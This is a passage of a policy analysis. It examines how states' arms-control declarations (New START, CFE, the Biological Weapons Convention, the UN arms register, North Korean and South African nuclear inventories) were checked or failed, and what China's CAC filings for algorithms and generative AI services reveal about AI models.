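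An error in such an exchange matters less than one in New START because there is no ceiling on tanks that an undeclared battalion could put a state over. Neighbours mostly want to know whether a build-up near the border is the exercise that was announced. They can often judge that from where the units go and how long they stay, without an exact count. Miotto makes a similar argument about a drone that navigates with AI. A neighbour who sees one at the border may care less about how well its software works than about why it is there.

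Russia's war against Ukraine has damaged the trust on which the Vienna Document depends. OSCE members formally discussed between 2019 and 2021 whether to update it for military uses of AI, but Miotto considers an update unlikely any time soon. The document still uses its 2011 categories. As armies acquire equipment that the forms do not mention, the exchange will cover less of what worries states, even if they fill in every form correctly.

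### How New START ended

New START's inspections stopped before its data exchange did. The United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the United States wanted to resume them, but in August Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own lacked equal access. In November Russia called off a commission meeting in Egypt, as the Arms Control Association reported, and later refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions over the war in Ukraine.

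In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the New START treaty, and on 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States replied that the suspension had no legal force. It withheld its own data update that March, and on 1 June it stopped most of the remaining exchange by withholding notifications. The U.S. State Department (2023) described four countermeasures in all, which it called proportionate and reversible, and said they were meant to press Russia to comply again. Both countries said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but Russia did not resume the exchange before the treaty expired.

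In its assessment of 2024, made without Russian data or inspections, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It also thought that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this suspicion came from national technical means, so American sensors could detect a possible violation but not confirm it. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty about the exact number but not eliminated it.

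Russia's refusal to admit inspectors was weak evidence of cheating, as Iraq's had been in the 1990s. Even if Russia had been complying, it might have kept inspectors out because it was angry about American support for Ukraine.

The loss of information can push both sides to build more weapons even if neither has cheated. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence estimates would widen from narrow figures to ranges of possibilities. He warned that military commanders would become more cautious and ask for more forces. The data already exchanged will help for a while, but it becomes less useful with each unreported movement.

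In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired. According to Liang, American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. On 11 February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty.

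The promise to respect the limits thus outlasted the means of checking it by almost three years. A government can stop sending data in a day, with little harm to itself, and resume just as quickly. Loading extra warheads onto missiles takes longer and gives the rival a reason to do the same. A state that wants to show displeasure will therefore tend to cut off information first, when mistrust makes it most valuable. Simpler exchanges may last longer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States and Russia were still notifying each other of missile launches in February 2026, after New START's much more revealing exchange had ended.

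During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union tried, with some success, to keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. Russia now rejects that separation. Two days before the treaty expired, its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said Moscow would need to see far-reaching changes in overall American policy towards Russia before resuming a dialogue on strategic stability. China seems to take a similar view. In 2024 it suspended strategic talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Similar disputes could stop an exchange of AI records between Washington and Beijing, even if every entry were true.

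## False and partial declarations, and how they were found

A declaration can fail in four ways. A state may declare something untrue (falsehood), leave out something it should have declared (omission), move or relabel something so that the rules no longer count it (reclassification), or send nothing (silence). States have done all four since the 1980s. A check that exposes one can easily miss the others.

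### North Korea's single campaign

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report on its nuclear material. Its officials showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium, which they said they had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation, or "campaign", in 1990. The country's foreign minister told a visiting American delegation that the agency could see anything it liked, even facilities missing from the initial report, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

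Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste at the plant that had produced both by dissolving used reactor fuel and separating out the plutonium. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. If North Korea's account was true, the plutonium and the waste should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel.

In July 1992, about two months after North Korea made its declaration, inspectors began to notice that their findings contradicted it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the contradictions. According to an account on a United Nations website, the agency's analyses pointed to several reprocessing campaigns, so North Korea must have separated more plutonium than it had declared.

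The samples did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so the agency wanted to examine places where it thought North Korea kept other nuclear waste. In September 1992 North Korea allowed brief visits to two of them. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, inspectors saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, and the agency later received information that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused to let inspectors return to take samples or visit a further site. It objected that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party.

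On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. On 1 April, almost eleven months after the initial report, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. North Korea's refusal of access was stronger evidence than Iraq's, because inspectors already had laboratory results contradicting the declaration.

North Korea's detailed declaration also made the inspectors' work easier, because it gave the laboratory more to test than a vaguer one would have. North Korea named a year, a number of campaigns and a source of fuel, and handed over material that could confirm or contradict each claim.

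### Soviet army units in the navy

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. On 18 November 1990, the day before they signed it, 22 states exchanged data on their forces in Vienna. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, it had held 41,580 in July 1988. Its combined total of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles had fallen from 141,780 to 63,870 over the same period.

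The Soviet army had destroyed, exported or converted some of this equipment, but had sent much of it east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (1990) had reported a week earlier that the weapons moved to Soviet Asia included nearly 17,000 tanks. The declared figure could therefore be correct and still mislead anyone who took the fall as a measure of disarmament, because the army could bring those tanks back.

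The transfers also reduced what inspectors could see. Units that had given up all their treaty-limited equipment no longer counted as places to inspect, so the number of inspectable units and sites fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. A Soviet ambassador had told other diplomats in early October to expect 1,600.

Within a few weeks, diplomats found a second problem in the same books. The Soviet high command had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given more equipment to a new coastal defence force. Together these naval units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Another 1,791 armoured vehicles had gone to the Strategic Rocket Forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists site, all such transfers came to 6,289 items. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces and that none of the naval equipment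 therefore counted against its limits.

American officials disagreed about the motive. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Pentagon officials mostly saw "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military. Others thought the Soviet General Staff was making a point about naval forces, which the treaty excluded at American insistence.

Inspectors could not have exposed this reclassification by counting tanks, because they would have found them in the units where the data books listed them. A national total would also have hidden the transfer, but the agreed format required each state to list its units and the structure they belonged to. Diplomats noticed the change because they had this detail and could compare the books with the forces they had discussed during the negotiations.

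The dispute lasted seven months. In June 1991 the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement that it would count the naval equipment against its treaty limits. The naval units stayed closed to routine inspection, although other states could still demand a challenge inspection. The Soviet Union also made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items east of the Urals and to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it. The other governments had some leverage because the treaty could not take effect until they ratified it. By contrast, a state that relabels entries in its own AI register does not have to explain the change to its rivals.

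### A weapons programme missing from the biological returns

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire category of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other annual returns instead. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), states are now asked to report on their laboratories, vaccine plants, laws and biological defence programmes, on outbreaks of disease, and on any past offensive or defensive research. Returns are due by 15 April.

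The Soviet Union helped found this exchange while running a very large secret programme to develop biological weapons. Its returns, which began in 1987, did not mention the programme. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when people died of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. They got much firmer evidence in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet institute involved in the work, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia admitted to a past offensive programme in its annual return.

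The programme had gone undeclared for about five years in the returns and seventeen under the convention. Other governments learned of it from a defector, and Russia confirmed it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Negotiators cannot rely on a defection or a collapse happening by a set date.

The form was still of some use in the end, because members had added the question about past programmes only in 1991, and the new Russian government therefore faced a direct question. Such a question can be worth asking even if the answer isn't verified, because a state that falsely answers "none" puts a specific lie on record, whereas one that left the topic out of a general report could later plead a misunderstanding.

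Today's returns would probably do little better against a determined cheat. Diplomats broadly agree that the returns are not detailed enough to assess compliance, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report by an independent observer of the convention's meetings. The convention has no international organisation to implement it, only a support unit that members decided in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists further weaknesses, including doubts about accuracy and completeness, restricted access to many returns, and a lack of analysis. The last two mean that an error can go unnoticed for years.

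Participation has improved, from 106 returns in 2023 to 113 in 2024, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit had received returns from 108 of the 189 members by 12 September 2025. Members still dispute whether sending one is voluntary. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) records that some want to make it compulsory. At the meeting it covers, Bhutan's delegates said that states mainly lacked the resources to complete the forms, not the political will, which is a reason to read little into a missing return from a small country.

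Asking for more detail might make the returns more useful but reduce their number. Collecting the information also helps governments at home, because ministries that rarely talk to each other have to find out which laboratories the country has. For some governments, this may be the main benefit.

Attempts to add verification have so far failed. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 is trying again, but it needs consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group was still arguing over its draft report in August 2026, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. States also disagree over the wording of the forms. Russia wants them to cover military laboratories that a state runs abroad, which would require some states to disclose much more than others.

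### The UN Register and the states that file nothing

The UN Register of Conventional Arms also works without inspectors, but readers can partly check it by comparing exporters' reports with importers' reports. The General Assembly created it in 1991. By 31 May each year, governments report the major weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, in seven categories from battle tanks to missiles, as well as small arms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says 175 states have reported at least once.

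Far fewer do so in any one year. According to UNODA, the number fell from 74 in 2023 to 65 in 2024, about a third of the UN's 193 members. Figures in Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026), compiled for the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat, show that the Register held about 70 returns for 2025 transfers by late August 2026. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) reminded governments that the General Assembly had again called for universal participation in December 2025.

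Yet UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly regularly. Every sale has a seller and a buyer, so one can reveal what the other leaves out. If an exporter reports sending 30 tanks to a country that files nothing, that country's neighbours still learn about the tanks. An analyst can compare the two figures when both governments report, but most states file nothing in a typical year. Many sales will therefore have only one figure, and the analyst cannot tell whether an exporter that reported 30 tanks actually sent 40.

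The check fails when both governments want to hide a sale. It also does not cover weapons a country builds for itself, because states do not have to report national production or existing stocks. A state could double its tank force from its own factories and still correctly report no imports.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee that states will do so either. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report their arms exports and imports every year, but by late August 2026 only 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025 (61 per cent) had arrived. The figure for 2015 is 87 per cent, but comparing the two years overstates the decline because many states report late. Nijs also gives the rates at the first annual conference after each reporting year, which are easier to compare. They started at 72 per cent and have since stayed between 54 and 64 per cent. The rise in secrecy is clearer. States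 withheld 8 per cent of the reports for 2015 from the public, and 30 per cent of those for 2025.

These governments have at least answered each other, but an outside analyst sees the same blank as if they had filed nothing.

| Failure | Example | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | North Korea declared one plutonium campaign | Laboratory analysis of samples | Two months to the first contradictions, eleven to a formal finding |
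| Omission | The Soviet Union left its biological weapons programme out of its returns | A defector, then Russia's own admission | Two years until the defection, five until the admission |
| Reclassification | The Soviet Union moved army equipment to naval units | Comparison of detailed data with the forces discussed in the talks | A few weeks to notice, seven months to settle |
| Silence | Most UN members send the Register no return in a typical year | A count of returns; exporters' reports fill some gaps | Visible once the deadline passes |

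Omissions took the longest to expose, and the exchange of declarations helped least with them. Sampling worked in North Korea because inspectors had material to sample, and the comparison worked in Vienna because the reassigned tanks were still in the records. The Soviet biological returns, however, had no entry to check. Outside evidence of an omission can come from a defector, a trading partner, or records that show what the declaration should contain.

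### South Africa and mismatches without deceit

South Africa gave inspectors such records. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and declared its nuclear material as it stood on 30 September. The declaration included several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium, melted into ingots. Inspectors could weigh the ingots to check the declared amount, but they also had to establish that South Africa had no others.

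To do this, they had to reconstruct how much the country had produced in total. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the amount that comes out in the two streams, plus losses. If the records show that a plant should have produced 500 kilograms and the state declares 400, the other 100 kilograms need an explanation.

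South Africa provided a report on the completeness of its inventory and opened every place the inspectors asked to visit, including closed facilities. It also handed over operating records from its pilot enrichment plant. The IAEA reported in 1992 that the inspectors did not consider these sufficient at first, and that South Africa agreed to do more. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, the check was possible only because the South Africans had broken their own rules by keeping 15 years of records. A state that destroys old files on schedule may later be unable to prove that its declaration is true.

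The figures did not match at first. In January 1993 the US government told Congress that it had "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium* reported that there might be an innocent explanation, because some uranium is lost during enrichment and the product weighs less than simple arithmetic suggests. The plant had also worked badly, producing less weapon-grade uranium than expected, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015). Anyone who estimated output from the plant's design would therefore have concluded that South Africa was hiding some.

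Small measurement errors can also look like missing bomb material. If a plant leaves 500 tonnes of depleted uranium and the measured share of uranium-235 in it is off by a hundredth of a percentage point, the error amounts to 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that South Africa had about 731 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs at about 61 kilograms each. He also found an unexplained inventory difference large enough for two more bombs. A difference that large is alarming, but measurement error could produce one in an honest state's records.

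On 24 March 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty, as *Arms Control Today* reported in *South Africa reveals it had six nuclear weapons until 1990*. Its 1991 declaration had covered the nuclear material but had not disclosed the weapons programme. The IAEA then examined both the former programme and the inventory, and in September 1993 it reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete. The verification took about two years in all.

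Inspectors found discrepancies in the figures declared by both South Africa and North Korea. South Africa responded by giving them more records and more access, which made an innocent explanation easier to test, while North Korea refused them access to the sites where they might have tested its explanation.

The CFE dispute also included a large mistake, mostly on the American side. Soon after the exchange of data books, US officials told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists site. A press report, *Moscow's CFE Data Proves to Be False*, gives a smaller revision, from 40,000 to 17,000. The Soviet foreign minister had listed the movements in a letter to Washington a month before the treaty was signed.

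Richard Kerr of the CIA said that some weapons had reached their destinations east of the Urals about a month after the signing. American intelligence could not tell whether this broke the treaty, because it did not know where the weapons had started from.

Two states' returns to the UN Register can also disagree for innocent reasons. An exporter may record tanks when they leave port in December, while the importer records them when they arrive in January and so includes them in the next year's return. Governments may also put the same vehicle in different categories. An analyst should compare several years and ask both governments what they counted before accusing either of lying.

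The CFE treaty gave each state 90 days to correct its initial data and answer questions about it. This gave members a formal way to tell mistakes from deliberate choices, since a clerical mistake should have been corrected in the revised figures. On 14 February 1991, the day before the deadline, the Soviet Union submitted its update with the disputed naval transfers unchanged. The US secretary of state, James Baker, announced the same day that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate.

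## What China's algorithm and generative AI filings show

Chinese companies write their AI filings for a domestic regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content in China and publishes a small part of each filing. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and its local offices had registered another 955 applications built on such services, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A published entry doesn't show whether officials tested the service, so a foreign reader has to rely on the rules and on people who know the procedure to judge how careful the review was.

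### Three sets of rules, two filings

The system began with rules for recommendation algorithms, which select the videos, search results or delivery jobs a user sees. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. In Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), Article 24 gives a provider ten working days after launching a service to report its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the "content intended to be publicized". The authority then has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it grants the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. The text lists no ground for refusal except incomplete papers.

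The filing duty covers only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". An earlier CAC rule applies this phrase to forums, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and similar services. In practice it covers more services than these, and Wang and Yang advise companies in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* that it may include almost any service that gives information to the public. A company that used false documents to file loses its filing and, in serious cases, pays a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). A large platform would barely notice the fine but might be harmed by losing its filing.

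In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, voices and video. Firms must file whether they offer the technology to the public or supply it to others, so one model can appear twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The August 2024 batch of filings alone added 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

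The third set, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023 and covers generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Its Article 17 mostly repeats the older duties to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm under the 2022 rules. In practice, however, the CAC set up a second, much more demanding filing for generative AI services and kept the first. Chinese lawyers speak of a dual system, and one of them told Bit Wise that "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

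### One chatbot through the procedure

A company in Guangzhou that has built a chatbot for the public would normally begin with the algorithm filing. A guide from the city's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company manages algorithm safety, a security self-assessment and the text it proposes for publication. Bit Wise's sources described this stage as relatively easy and largely a formality.

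For the generative AI filing, the company requests a form from the provincial cyberspace office and runs its own evaluation. It then submits a safety assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for officials, some with its extra content controls switched on and some without. The accounts without these controls let officials see the model's unfiltered answers, which ordinary users cannot see.

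Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, they tell the company what to fix, and it revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. Once satisfied, they send the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the model again. If the service passes, it gets a number and an entry in the public list; otherwise the company has to repeat the filing. The process typically takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*, another ChinaTalk analysis.

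An application that only calls a model already on the list goes through a shorter process called registration. The local office handles registration, and the company does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

It is less clear how the officials test. Several Chinese lawyers with experience of the process gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts in interviews between April and June 2024. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said those offices only forwarded documents. Some said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies. They all agreed that politically and socially sensitive content took priority.

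A draft standard from October 2023 gives some idea of the pass mark. According to Matt Sheehan's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The standard also limited how many sensitive questions the model could refuse to answer, so a model could not pass by refusing them all.

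### A record or a licence

Specialists disagree about what the procedure amounts to. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, reported lawyers' observations that many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and no longer needed a licence before launch. Sheehan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Regulators, he wrote, had begun treating the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. (Both use "registration" in its everyday sense, for what Chinese law calls filing.)

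How much a foreign analyst can infer from an entry depends on who is right. The earlier worked example, in which untested chatbots got entries almost as often as tested ones, roughly matches Zhang's account. If officials instead withhold the number until they have tested the model, an untested chatbot's chance of an entry might fall from 0.8 to 0.2. An entry would then raise the probability of testing from 0.5 to 0.82, instead of to 0.53.

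The wording of the 2022 rules supports Zhang's view. They allow a company to file after it has launched, and they require the authority to accept complete filings. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a Chinese journal article, takes a similar position on what the law should be, arguing that the authority should receive the material and check procedure. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, notes that the legal nature of the filing is disputed, and criticises the unclear limits on what companies must file and the lack of rules on disclosure.

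The evidence from practice favours Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. Bit Wise concluded that regulators get access to these products before release and can keep them offline. Apple's experience is consistent with this. The Shanghai cyberspace office listed Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, as filed by 15 July 2026, according to Yicai's *上海市新增2款已备案生成式人工智能服务 Apple智能在列* (2026). Apple did not release a test version of some of the features to Chinese users until 4 November, and it planned the full release for December, according to ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). If Apple could have filed ten working days after launch, it would not have needed to complete the filing months earlier.

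An app store's announcement in 2023 is weaker evidence for the licensing view. On 31 July, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked the permits required to operate in China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) shows that the permit the store named came from the industry ministry, not the CAC, and that the generative AI measures were still two weeks from taking effect.

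Both scholars may be right, but about different filings. Zhang's account fits the algorithm filing and the registration of applications that reuse a filed model, while Sheehan's fits the generative AI filing. The rigor of review could also have changed since the 2024 interviews. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and considering a full review only for riskier models, and in August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The CAC has since accepted many more services each month, perhaps because it hired more testers or because it is testing less.

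English-language headlines tend to treat registration as approval. When the total reached 346 in March 2025, TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) said the regulator had given them the "green light". If Sheehan is right, that description is fair, but the approval comes from an internet regulator whose main concern is content. Even if an entry amounts to a licence, it therefore supports only a narrow claim about safety. A model could answer every political question acceptably and still be of great help to someone planning a cyberattack.

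### What companies submit and what the public sees

The first 30 algorithm entries appeared in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) compared them with the user manual for companies on the same website, which includes screenshots of some of the forms behind the entries. Companies submit information that the public entries left out. They name each dataset they trained on and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload their security self-assessment as a PDF.

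| Information | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, service, province, filing number | CAC | All of it |
| How the algorithm works | CAC | A short text that the company proposes (algorithm filing) |
| Training datasets and their sources | CAC | Nothing |
| Security self-assessment | CAC | Nothing |
| Blocked keywords and test questions | CAC (generative AI filing) | Nothing |
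| Test accounts, with and without filters | Officials who test the model | Nothing |

The short text can be true but contain almost no information. Weibo, a social media platform, has a "hot search" list of the topics that users are looking up most. The entry for it describes an algorithm that adds search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du observe that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. The entry gives no weights, and a reader could not use it to work out why a topic rose or vanished.

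Weibo did not have to publish more. Under Article 24, each provider submits the content it intends to publicise, so the company writes its own public description and the CAC publishes it beside an official number. A foreign reader might easily mistake this description for a finding by the regulator.

Some companies use their entries to defend their practices. In September 2020 a magazine exposé described how the delivery apps Meituan and Ele.me set deadlines so tight that riders ran red lights, and the outcry led to new rules. The two firms' later entries stress how they had relaxed the deadlines. According to Meituan's entry, its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and picks the longest. This is far more specific than Weibo's formula and may be accurate, but it is also what a company under criticism would most want readers to know, so it is a fair example of curated disclosure.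 Sheehan did not assess whether riders were better off, but he cites anecdotal evidence that their conditions remained gruelling.

Generative AI filings are more demanding than algorithm filings, but their public entries contain less information. When the CAC first published its generative AI list in April 2024, each entry gave the model's name, the filing entity, the territory and a number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. Officials may have tested a chatbot for months before it received this single-line entry, whereas a recommendation algorithm gets a paragraph after what was probably a brief review.

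The filing announcements for Apple Intelligence list the service, the filing company (Apple Technology Development (Shanghai)) and the devices, first phones and from November 2026 also tablets and laptops. They don't identify whose model runs the service, which an analyst of the AI rivalry would want to know first. That information came from other sources. ifeng cites a Reuters report that Apple had trained a model for China with Alibaba's support, and a statement by Alibaba that its Qwen model would be part of the service.

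Sheehan attributes the CAC's reticence to concern for trade secrets, and the 2022 rules forbid officials to disclose commercial secrets they learn during an assessment. But an outsider cannot tell whether a withheld file contains trade secrets or shows a careless review.

### What the counts include

Yicai Global (2024) reported that more than 190 services had completed the generative AI filing by August 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* has the figures for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) has those for the end of 2025. The August 2026 figures are in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

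| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | more than 190 | no figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings averaged about 20 a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations have recently grown faster, with 224 in September and October 2026 compared with 133 filings. Registrations now make up 43 per cent of all entries, and they cover products whose makers did not have to submit their own safety assessments.

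The totals appear to count every service that has ever passed, including any that have since closed. The 302 services at the end of 2024 plus the 446 that the CAC added in 2025 make exactly 748, and the 1,112 at the end of August 2026 plus 133 make exactly 1,245. Neither sum subtracts any closures, although the 2022 rules require a company to cancel its filing within 20 working days of ending a service. At least one Chinese chatbot has very likely shut down since 2024.

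Failed applications do not appear either. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may do this repeatedly for a long time without leaving any public record. In May 2024 the technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. The CAC had not necessarily rejected the rest. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Without a count of applications, a reader cannot calculate a rejection rate, which would be the simplest evidence of how strict the CAC is.

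The largest gap in the filings comes from Article 2 of the 2023 measures, which exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything. Qian notes that the lists also leave out military research, companies' internal systems and services abroad.

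Even for the services it covers, the list rarely records what changed after the first filing. DeepSeek, for example, released several models that differed greatly in ability, but Qian found a single entry for all of them, under the name "DeepSeek". In September and October 2026, the CAC reported changed information for only one service out of more than a thousand, although developers were constantly updating their models. The number on a chatbot's website may therefore refer to tests of a model that the company has since replaced.

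Many local governments also inflate the list by paying companies for each completed filing, because they cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities offer one-time payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan. These payments give a firm good reason to file even a lightly modified copy of someone else's model, and Qian warns against treating the counts as a measure of innovation.

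### What outsiders have learned from the lists

Each public entry contains little information, but the entries are useful together. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the deep synthesis and generative AI lists into one spreadsheet, current to April 2025. The spreadsheet held 3,739 tools, 3,234 from the deep synthesis list and 505 from the generative AI list. The CAC had counted 346 filed generative AI services at the end of March, so the 505 probably include registered applications. About 250 to 300 new tools were appearing each month.

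Each entry names a company and a province, so Trivium's analyst could show who was building AI and where. The tools came from about 2,000 companies, after roughly adjusting for subsidiaries. Nearly 80 per cent of the tools were from Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu. State-linked organisations had about 22 per cent of the tools, but the definition was broad and included firms in which a public fund owned a small stake. Only 13 foreign multinationals appeared, with 19 tools between them, mostly assistants for their own customers. IKEA's tool recommended products in its shopping app.

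The analyst acknowledged three limits in the data. Ownership information came from automated searches of state databases, and only a sample was checked. A DeepSeek model sorted the tools by industry, and the analyst reviewed 500 of its classifications. The lists also contained some duplicates. These limits matter little for findings with wide margins, such as the dominance of Beijing and Guangdong, but they make the 22 per cent figure approximate.

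The number of filings a developer has is almost no guide to its ability. In April 2025, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 tools in the filings and NetEase, a games and internet company, had 37. DeepSeek had three, so a foreign analyst who ranked Chinese developers by number of filings would have placed it near the bottom, even though it had just startled the industry.

Qian extended the analysis to more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025, and used it to question the idea of a single state-directed race. Private companies had led both model development and deployment since 2023. State-owned firms, hospitals and banks mostly filed narrow products such as customer-service assistants. Filings of new models jumped about six months after DeepSeek released R1, and filings of deployments jumped about three months after. These delays roughly match the time officials take to review each type of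 filing.

The findings that private companies lead are sound for products on the public market, but they are weaker evidence about China's AI effort as a whole, because nobody has to file the state's most sensitive projects. The count of state bodies also depends heavily on which list is used. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, had 41 tools in Trivium's combined data but only three models in Qian's generative AI data.

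### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

New rules have since widened what companies must report. The most direct change concerns services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions and virtual partners. Five government bodies issued interim measures for these services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July (Duan, Wang and colleagues, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 2026). The measures do not cover services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as ordinary customer-service bots and work assistants (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

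A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches such a service or adds such a feature, and again if new technology substantially changes the service or once it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) lists these triggers, along with risks to national security or the public interest. They partly close the gap over updates, because a provider that swaps the model behind a companion app may now have to submit a new assessment.

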